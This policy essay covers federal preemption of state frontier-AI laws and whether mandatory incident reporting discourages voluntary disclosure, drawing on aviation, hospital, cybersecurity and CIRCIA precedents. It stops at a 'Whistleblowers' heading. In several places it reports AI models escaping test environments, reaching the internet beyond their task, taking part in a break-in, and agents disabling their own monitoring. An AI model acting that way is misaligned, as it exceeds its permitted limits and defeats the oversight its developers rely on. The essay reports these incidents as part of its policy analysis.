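The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory is that a state forces a developer to deceive consumers if it makes the developer's model change truthful answers. But a policy statement is not a binding rule, and the theory would not apply to SB 53, which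 does not regulate a model's answers.

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 returned the question to Congress, urging it to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", which the administration could not do itself.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or mortgage decisions, to take reasonable care to avoid discriminatory results. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained and evaluated those systems. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

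xAI sued on 9 April. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its four claims: the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. xAI said it would have to redesign or retrain its Grok model to comply.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department claimed only that the act violated equal protection. It argued that companies could avoid liability for unequal results only by treating people differently according to race or sex, and that the act unlawfully permitted discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

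Colorado put up little resistance. Its governor, Jared Polis, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, had both expressed reservations about the act before the suit. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI would file after the state finished writing its detailed rules. The pause began with that agreement, and the court order that followed did not find the act unconstitutional, so WLF overstates the order's significance when it counts it as the task force's first win.

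On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on the original act by then, so the challenge to it is probably moot. Colorado's legislature gave the administration much of what it wanted, but the case produced no precedent to use against other states.

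### No known suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act

No suit challenging either act was publicly known by early December 2026. The Justice Department intervened in the Colorado case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers equal-protection suits. It could not simply do the same here, because the frontier acts do not mention race, sex or discrimination. It would have to argue that the acts violate free speech or burden interstate commerce, and the free-speech rights belong to the developers, not the department.

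A developer would therefore be the more natural plaintiff, but the largest ones have had little reason to bring an expensive lawsuit when they can comply with a short document. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Even xAI, which has sued over two other state AI laws, has published a safety framework under SB 53. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls that framework "barebones" but says it technically complies.

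### The June 2026 House draft

On 4 June Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would have kept laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection law, and laws on what happens after a model is deployed.

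The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could preempt all three frontier acts. Part of SB 53 might have survived, because a report about a model already on sale arguably concerns events after deployment.

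Bullock expected the clause to cover much more than the frontier acts. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but courts have often looked at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the AI clause by describing a rule about training as a rule about sales. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly preempt California's training-data law and Colorado's replacement act, and might preempt some laws that protect children from chatbots.

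In return, developers would have had federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's reporting rule with the states' rules. The federal definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it would have covered the theft of model weights even if no one was known to have been harmed, but it left out cases where a model deceived its developer.

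The draft satisfied few people. A Democratic House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and Anthropic wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, according to WLF.

### The July bill and the November elections

Obernolte and Trahan had narrowed the preemption by the time they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of law the clause targeted. A state could still have argued that an existing act did not impose a "new" obligation.

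Under the July bill, a state attorney general could also opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53's penalty does not increase by the day.

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reported that they had won 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats undecided.

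Trahan published a revised plan on 19 November with what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also preserve stronger state laws, so the new Congress is unlikely to pass anything like the June clause. But the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so Trump could block a bill that he thought left the states too much power.

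A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in some ways and weaker in others. If a state gave developers 72 hours to report and the federal deadline were 15 days, the state rule would plainly be stronger. But if the state required reports only after an injury, while the federal law covered every theft of model weights, the state law would have a stricter deadline but looser coverage. A court might then have to compare the two laws provision by provision.

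### SB 53's own route to a federal standard

California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It need not require reporting to California.

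A developer that wants to use the substitute must first tell the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law and the attorney general can sue. A developer could therefore make even a voluntary federal guideline binding on itself by choosing this route.

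This differs from preemption because California decides whether the federal standard is good enough, and must revoke the designation if the standard stops qualifying. The clause also covers only incident reporting, so a large developer would still have to publish its safety framework and risk assessments under state law. No federal reporting law for frontier developers is in force, so the office has no obvious standard to designate. The June draft would have been hard to designate because it was stricter than SB 53 on stolen weights but did not cover deception.

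### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of a single national rule argue that 50 different state regimes waste money and are hardest on start-ups. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* adds that Polis, a Democrat, asked Congress to preempt laws like the one his state had passed. That law applied to a wide range of businesses that use AI, but the frontier acts are much alike, and most start-ups will never train a model large enough to fall under them.

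The patchwork of state laws could still grow. Illinois has added audit requirements, New York can add reporting duties by rule, and other states were passing more AI laws six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Defenders of the states see this as useful experimentation. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* treats state laws as a starting point for Congress. The June draft supports that view, since Bullock found that it copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word.

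A better argument for federal action is that the states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. Bullock cites the Illinois audits as an example. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, the Illinois act sets only general standards for audits, and the state has no express power to write more detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards for audits and safety frameworks.

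This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to displace state laws. Congress could create federal auditors and leave SB 53 in force. The practical reason for preemption is that Republicans such as Obernolte accepted new federal duties in exchange for it, and might not have supported them otherwise. After November that trade is less useful in Congress, though it may still matter to a president who could veto the bill.

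Timing favours the states, which have passed three frontier laws while Congress has passed none. A three-year bar would have blocked whatever they might have enacted in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Obernolte's side could reply that the bar was temporary and that Congress could update its own law if the dangers changed, but Congress's record on AI makes such an update hard to rely on.

Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replace only the state rules on the same subjects. The July bill came close to that. Its value would have depended on the rules written by the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Bullock says, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If those rules had been weak, California's attorney general could have enforced them, but the state could not have replaced them with stronger ones.

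## Whether compulsory reporting reduces voluntary reporting

Lawmakers who require developers to report incidents expect officials to learn more as a result. Some critics expect the opposite, arguing that a developer that fears punishment will send only the few reports the law demands and stop giving informal warnings. The dispute matters most for near misses, because the state acts mostly cover incidents only after someone has been injured.

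### How a duty could silence a developer

When a statute defines which incidents a company must report, it also makes clear which ones the company may keep to itself. An engineer might previously have told a contact at another company about a model's strange escape attempt, but lawyers at the engineer's own company may now want to review the description first, and they may decide that nobody outside needs it.

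Fear of an investigation can also change what a company records. An attorney general can subpoena internal messages, so engineers may write less down. They may also discuss an incident only with lawyers present, because American courts generally protect confidential legal advice. This would harm safety inside the company too, since new engineers would have fewer records of past incidents to learn from.

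The opposing argument is that there is little voluntary reporting to lose. A developer that discloses a near miss worries its customers and attracts bad press, while its rivals learn about the weakness without disclosing anything themselves. Each developer therefore does best by reading the others' reports and publishing none of its own. A duty that applies to all developers removes much of the advantage of staying silent.

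A law can impose a duty to report without a power to punish, or the reverse, and evidence from other industries suggests that the two have different effects. Both sides of the debate tend to treat them as one.

### A model of the decision to share a near miss

Suppose a developer finds that one of its agents switched off part of its own monitoring for an hour. The agent did no damage, and no law requires a report. The developer is deciding whether to tell other developers and a government office.

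A developer can expect to gain from sharing information when B is greater than q × L. Here B is the benefit it expects from sharing, such as outside help with the repair, q is the added chance that someone uses the information against it, and L is the loss if that happens.

Suppose a developer would get help worth €2 million by sharing a near miss, while a lawsuit and lost customers would cost it €30 million. If sharing adds a 5 percent chance of that loss, the expected loss is €1.5 million, and the developer shares. Then a reporting law takes effect that does not cover this near miss, but the office that receives reports can pass them to an attorney general, who might argue that the event was reportable after all. If the added chance rises to 10 percent, the expected loss becomes €3 million, and the developer stays silent. With these amounts, the developer stops sharing once the added chance,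 q, passes 6.7 percent (2 ÷ 30).

The same law could also lower L, the developer's loss from disclosing an incident. If every rival has to report incidents, customers may see one company's disclosure as ordinary. If that halved the loss to €15 million, the developer would share again.

| Situation | B (€ million) | q | L (€ million) | q × L (€ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 2 | 5% | 30 | 1.5 | Share |
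| After the law, with more legal risk | 2 | 10% | 30 | 3.0 | Stay silent |
| After the law, with rivals reporting too | 2 | 10% | 15 | 1.5 | Share |

Some developers would not have shared information even before the law. If help were worth only €1 million, for example, a developer would not have gained by sharing, so the law could not reduce its voluntary reporting. The size of any chilling effect therefore depends on how much developers were sharing beforehand.

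The main economic argument for compulsory reporting is that developers don't consider the public's interest when deciding whether to share information. A developer would withhold a warning that might save other companies €50 million if it stood to lose more than it gained by sharing it.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

Aviation has the longest record of voluntary safety reporting. On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

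The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots and controllers largely refused to take part because the agency could also fine them or suspend their licences. An earlier FAA scheme, described in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), had given them reason to be wary. It collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. After about a year the agency withdrew the immunity it had promised, and so few reports arrived that it abandoned the scheme.

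In April 1976 the FAA handed the new programme to NASA, which had aviation safety researchers and no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff removed anything that could identify the person reporting. The FAA agreed not to discipline anyone involved in an incident that somebody had reported in time. This promise did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still act on reckless conduct it learned about from another source.

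Aviation safety reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over collecting them, and soon exceeded 5,000 a year, compared with the 2,000 the program's designers had expected. These figures come largely from testimony to Congress by pilots' and controllers' groups, which wanted to keep the immunity. The change also combined immunity with a new, more trusted recipient, so it is impossible to tell from the increase which mattered more.

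In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the immunity. He told Congress that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324 against them. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for checking with NASA.

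They settled on a narrower immunity that protected only the person who filed the report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current terms. The agency may still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within 10 days.

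Pilots kept reporting after they lost the broader protection. By 1997 NASA was receiving 32,000 reports a year, up from about 3,000 in the early days, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Pilots therefore seem to report largely because their reports are confidential and go to a recipient that cannot punish them. However, growing air traffic explains part of the increase. Eisenbraun also predicted that the narrower rule would generate more reports, because each crew member would now need to file one to be safe.

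Under the FAA's terms, a report to NASA does not replace any report that other rules require, so American pilots have had both voluntary and compulsory reporting for fifty years.

### When Denmark made reporting compulsory

The American programme has always been voluntary, so it provides better evidence about the effect of fear of punishment than about the effect of a duty to report. Denmark tried both publicity and a duty to report within a few years of each other.

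In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). Christensen, a director at the authority, recalls that airlines complained and that the country's accident investigators stopped sending the authority supplementary information.

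In 2001 Denmark's parliament made it illegal to fail to report an aviation safety occurrence. It also made it illegal to disclose a report and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who had filed it. Over the following two years pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The aviation authority also began to receive a type of air traffic control report that people had not previously sent, which made up about 24 percent of the 3,617 reports it received in 2002.

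This is probably the best evidence against the claim that a duty by itself discourages people from reporting. It is still weak evidence that a duty increases reporting, because the law introduced the duty and the protections together. The authority was also evaluating its own system and had no comparison group. Its paper does not give the baseline year for the 75 percent increase. If reports in that year were as low as in 1998, the increase would have brought them back to only about 88 percent of their 1996 level.

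Prosecution seems to have reduced reporting in the Netherlands, as publicity did in Denmark. In 2000, police prosecuted three Amsterdam air traffic controllers over a runway incident two years earlier. Controllers' reports then halved, according to a FlightGlobal editorial. The figure came from the controllers' own agency. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had not seen a similar fall across the continent, though it warned that unwarranted prosecution creates a "don't get caught" culture, as Moxon reported.

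Since 2015 an EU regulation has provided for both compulsory and voluntary aviation safety reports in every member state, and it protects people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, cites the regulation as proof that reporting can be compulsory without being punitive. Reports in the EU's central database grew from just over 200,000 in 2015 to about 291,000 in 2019, faster than expected from earlier trends and air traffic. But many national authorities do not separate compulsory from voluntary reports, so the total does not show whether voluntary reports rose or fell.

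Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of airline pilots fly similar routes, and NASA can remove the name and airline from a report and still leave it useful. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an account of a research model that escaped and attacked another company would point to its developer even without a name.

### Hospitals and drug reactions

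US hospitals make both compulsory and voluntary reports of patient harm, so the two can be compared. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined 94 cases of patient harm that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported 5 of the 15 events that federal or state rules required them to report, and 7 of the 79 that they were free not to report.

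Hospitals reported 33 percent of events when they had a duty to report and 9 percent when they did not. Both rates are low, and the sample is so small that one more compulsory report would have raised the first by almost 7 percentage points. The events that hospitals must report are also likely to be more serious, which could explain some of the difference. But the figures are inconsistent with the idea that hospitals would volunteer most of what they know if the law did not require it.

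Many harm events go unreported because staff do not recognize them as harm, and neither a duty to report nor a promise of immunity would produce reports of those events. In a companion study, the inspector general asked 154 hospitals about 266 harm events, and 49 percent of the events were missing from the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the most common reason was that staff did not think of the event as harm, which explained 46 percent of the missed events.

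Since 16 December 2019, Canada's Vanessa's Law has required hospitals to report serious adverse drug reactions to the national health department, so reporting before and after that date can be compared. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, drew 500 patient records at random from one Quebec hospital, 125 for each year from 2018 to 2021. They identified 302 serious events and found no sign that staff had reported any of them, before or after the requirement began.

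The hospital's internal registry contained 76 reports from the two years after the law, for about 32,000 hospital stays. At that rate, a sample of 250 patients from those years would contain fewer than one report on average, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The study still shows that the duty achieved little. If serious events were as common among all patients as in the sample, the hospital reported about 0.4 percent of them.

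The rule can hardly have reduced voluntary reporting, because there was almost none before it. The hospital's staff were probably busy or unaware of the rule. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation*, which describes software that builds reporting into clinicians' ordinary records, notes that Canadian hospitals ran extensive education campaigns even though earlier research had suggested that legal mandates and campaigns would have limited success.

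Drug companies behave differently from hospital staff, and they resemble AI developers more closely. Canada requires manufacturers to report serious reactions to their own products. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* reports that people and companies with a legal duty to report sent 93.6 percent of Canada's reports in one year. The total rose from 22,211 reports in 2010 to 96,559 in 2019, and almost all of that rise came before the hospital duty began. A manufacturer has a department for this work and a licence it could lose. But many of its reports pass on complaints from doctors and patients, who could complain to the government directly if the company didn't report them. If an AI developer hides an internal incident, outsiders are less likely to be able to reveal it.

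### Data breaches and shared warnings

Breach-notification laws require companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, using federal data from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 percent. This may have been because people protected their accounts or because companies protected their data. The study did not measure whether companies became less willing to share other information.

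*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. It found that lawyers often take charge after a breach, tell outside investigators not to put their findings in a written report, and limit who inside the company may see the conclusions. Critics of compulsory AI reporting predict similar behavior. But the lawyers were mainly worried about private lawsuits, which a company can face whether it disclosed a breach voluntarily or because the law required it. Interviews also cannot show how much more the companies would have written down without that fear.

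Legal protection has not always been enough to keep companies sharing information. A 2015 American law shielded companies from lawsuits when they gave the government technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the amount of this information in the government's automated exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The auditors partly blamed weak efforts to recruit and keep contributors. In terms of the model, the law had lowered q, but B was too small. NASA, by contrast, sends pilots a monthly newsletter of lessons from their reports and warns airports about specific hazards, so people who report can see that somebody uses the information.

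### What researchers recommend for AI

Recent papers on AI incidents mostly favour combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report on which California based SB 53, recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by the people who use their models. It acknowledged that a legal duty does not ensure reporting, citing evidence that vaccine reactions often go unreported even when reporting is compulsory. It also pointed to the federal cybersecurity agency's web portal, which accepts both kinds of report.

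*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes a similar position but gives more weight to incentives. It suggests offering liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits to companies that disclose near misses, and setting deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days for compulsory reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that, punishment aside, companies may under-report because they fear exposing their intellectual property. It compares this problem to the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

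These recommendations rest on evidence from other industries because AI has little data of its own. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A developer whose staff are afraid to speak up might therefore not learn of many of its own failures, let alone report them to anyone else.

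### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Some developers did voluntarily report near misses in 2026. In April, during testing at Anthropic, a researcher told an early Mythos model to escape its isolated environment and send a message. The model succeeded, then went beyond the task and found a way onto the wider internet. On 20 July, a day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED reported both incidents.

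No law required either disclosure, which suggests that developers sometimes disclose events without a legal duty. SB 53 had been in force since January, and OpenAI still described an event that the law did not cover. But KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had revealed nothing similar at that point, and that their silence did not mean nothing had happened. Meta and Google disclosed incidents later in the summer, after the subject had become front-page news.

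OpenAI appears to have become more guarded with officials once they started to investigate. Johnson reported that California alleges the company's answers to subpoenas contained little beyond public material. But the company kept publishing. In early October, after Alabama and California had both served subpoenas, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

California then cited that disclosure in its lawsuit. This is the loss that q stands for in the model, and every other developer could see it. A lawyer at a rival company can now cite the case when arguing against publishing the next blog post. The state could reply that it would have sued anyway, and that a company shouldn't gain protection from a lawsuit by publishing the evidence first.

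OpenAI's behaviour is a poor test of whether compulsion reduces voluntary reporting, because the company hardly ever faced legal demands without intense press coverage. Within five weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, it faced the EU's new enforcement powers, a letter from 15 attorneys general and a subpoena from Alabama. Officials also tend to investigate the incidents that get the most press coverage, so the companies under the most legal pressure will usually also have the most to fear from publicity.

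The more basic problem is that outsiders can count disclosures but not undisclosed near misses. Six disclosures in a year would show far more openness if there were seven incidents than if there were seven hundred. California alleges that OpenAI made public 27 of more than 80 losses of control, and these counts are the nearest thing to a total for any company. If researchers had a date for each incident, they could check whether the share that OpenAI published fell after the first subpoena. They would still need to compare OpenAI with a developer that had similar press coverage but faced no legal demands. Anthropic is a possible comparison because its models broke into outside organisations that same summer, but the European Commission has questioned it too.

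## Writing reporting laws that keep voluntary channels open

California quoted OpenAI's own publications in its lawsuit against the company. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not limit what officials may do with them, so it would not stop the state from using a confidential report in the same way. A legislature that wants developers to volunteer near misses has to decide whether the public can see the reports, what officials may do with them, who receives them, and what a developer gains by sending one.

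### What the public may see

The simplest way to keep reports confidential is to exempt them from public-records law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from the internal use of models, and employees' reports. Its stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". For example, a description of an unfixed flaw in a developer's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit it.

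But the exemption covers a report "of a critical safety incident", and a near miss usually isn't one, so a developer that voluntarily reports a near miss can't be sure the exemption applies. Another part of California's records law might protect the report, but the developer's lawyers would want to identify that part before sending anything. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a few words to cover voluntary reports.

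The public gets only the emergency office's annual summaries, which leave out company names. Readers will have only a handful of companies to guess from if the office describes a theft of model weights in any detail, but they may learn little more than the number of incidents if it leaves the detail out.

Customers choosing a model and voters judging the law have good reasons to want more than that. One compromise would be to publish a fuller account of each compulsory report, with the developer's name, once the developer has had six months to fix the weakness.

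Article 78 of the EU's AI Act leaves more to officials' judgement than SB 53, which exempts a whole class of documents. The article requires the Commission, and anyone else applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings. People in the EU can ask the Commission for a document under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. This makes the public more likely to learn about a grave danger, but a developer can't be certain that its report will stay confidential. In Denmark, a single successful request for aviation reports halved reporting.

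### What officials may do with a report

A use limitation bars officials from using what a company reports against that company for stated purposes. Congress wrote one into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government or one another. The act restricts regulatory use of the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. It also exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests, limits liability, and provides that sharing does not waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

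The 2015 act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. A developer that described how its own model had evaded the developer's monitoring would have to argue that the description fell into one of these categories.

The act's expiry date has caused more trouble. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and companies then went six weeks without its protection, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). It lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026. After Congress renewed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that repeated short extensions made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the act.

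As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire again on 11 December. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's annual defence bill would renew it for ten years but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants free-speech restrictions on the federal cybersecurity agency in return for a long renewal.

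The act continues to protect information that companies shared before a lapse, and any AI law should do the same. During a lapse, though, a company must either wait or share without protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that exchanges between companies "may collapse" without the act. The lapses so far were too short to test this warning, and sharing through the government's automated system had already fallen sharply while the act was in force.

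The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but limits how those reports can be used. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information obtained solely from such a report to regulate or penalise the company. No one can use the report in court, or the notes and drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it. The company's original logs and emails are not protected, and attaching them to a report does not shield them.

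CIRCIA has an exception for any regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. A company that files one report instead of two may therefore give its regulator the right to use that report.

Lawmakers would have to adapt CIRCIA for AI, because it treats the reporting company mainly as a victim. An AI developer may be the source of the attack, as OpenAI was at Hugging Face. CIRCIA lets officials use reports to prosecute "an offense arising out of a cyber incident", which would reassure a company that had been hacked but not a developer whose own agent did the hacking. Protecting the report but not the logs seems fairest, because the victim can still use the logs to prove its case.

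A state also can't promise as much as Congress can. CIRCIA binds officials in all fifty states. A use limitation in SB 53 would bind California's officials, but Alabama's attorney general could still demand a copy of the report from the developer.

### What a company loses by not reporting under CIRCIA

CIRCIA makes the use limitation depend partly on cooperation. If CISA's director has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident, the U.S. Code sets out this sequence:

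1. The director asks the company for information. If the company answers, its answer gets the same protection as a report.
2. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

If a company's answers to a subpoena reveal possible grounds for a penalty or prosecution, the director may pass them to a regulator or the Attorney General, who may use them against the company. A company that discloses nothing until it is subpoenaed therefore loses its main protection.

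Under CIRCIA, a company can skip the required report, wait to see whether anyone notices the incident, and still receive full protection for its answer if the director requests information. The law's provision on non-compliance sets no fine for the missed report. An AI law could keep the answer protected but fine the developer for missing the deadline. Even then, the director would need some reason to suspect an incident, and may have none if it happened inside the developer's own network.

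There is no evidence yet on how well this works, because under the U.S. Code CIRCIA's reporting duties begin only on the dates set in CISA's final rule. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* on 10 November that the rule had been under White House review since 1 October, a year after the legal deadline for finishing it. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Once the rule takes effect, covered companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

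### Who receives a report and who else may see it

In the EU, developers send serious incident reports to the AI Office, which can also investigate and fine them. The office can follow up a report at once, but developers know they are reporting to a body that could penalize them.

California chose its emergency office, which cannot fine anyone, to receive incident reports. But SB 53 lets that office or the attorney general share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they need not consider whether sharing it would discourage future reports.

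SB 53 leaves summaries of internal-use risk out of its provision on passing reports to other bodies, and lets only staff with a specific need to know see them. The same limits could reasonably apply to voluntary reports of near misses.

A body without enforcement powers, like NASA in aviation, is the easiest for a developer to trust, but it may learn of something urgent and be unable to act. CIRCIA deals with this by allowing federal agencies to share and use a report only for listed purposes, such as responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm.

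Once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report will also have to send it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA will have to honor any stricter confidentiality the first agency promised. An AI law needs a similar rule, or a developer will have to study the confidentiality rules of every office that might receive its report.

### A narrow duty and a protected channel for near misses

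SB 53 imposes a narrow reporting duty and does not clearly protect anything reported outside it. The July 2025 draft instead made more incidents reportable. CIRCIA also lets companies voluntarily report incidents that its duty does not cover. It protects those reports, and any extra detail a company adds to a compulsory report, in the same way as compulsory reports.

This works smoothly in CIRCIA because the act protects both compulsory and voluntary reports. If an AI law allowed fines based on compulsory reports but not on voluntary ones, a developer would have an incentive to describe a serious incident as a near miss. Such a law would have to provide that a voluntary report never satisfies the duty to report. It should also define that duty by facts rather than estimates of catastrophic risk.

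A developer cannot report an incident through any channel if it failed to notice the incident. OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training, but had not said whether it would monitor its own models if the law did not require it, as The Next Web noted.

### Credit for coming forward

When the European Commission sets a developer's fine under Article 101 of the AI Act, it must take account of the developer's Code of Practice commitments. This rewards a general promise, not necessarily candour about a particular incident. Article 101 does not mention cooperation, whereas Article 99, which covers fines for other breaches of the Act, lists as factors both the company's cooperation and whether it reported the breach itself. The Commission could still reduce a developer's fine for cooperating, since the amount must be proportionate, but the developer can't count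 on it.

A guaranteed discount would matter most to a developer that has already missed a deadline. Suppose disclosure would cost it €30 million in lost business and the fine would be another €30 million. Without a discount, confessing costs €60 million, the same as being caught, so the developer has no financial reason to confess. With a 50 percent discount on the fine, confessing costs €45 million, which is cheaper than staying silent if the developer thinks the chance of discovery is above 75 percent (45 ÷ 60). If the authority waived the whole fine, that threshold would still be 50 percent (30 ÷ 60).

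Discounts therefore persuade mainly companies that already expect to be found out. EU competition law offers full immunity to the first company that reveals a secret cartel, and this works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer hiding an incident has no co-conspirators outside the company, but its own employees could reveal it.

### Whistleblowers

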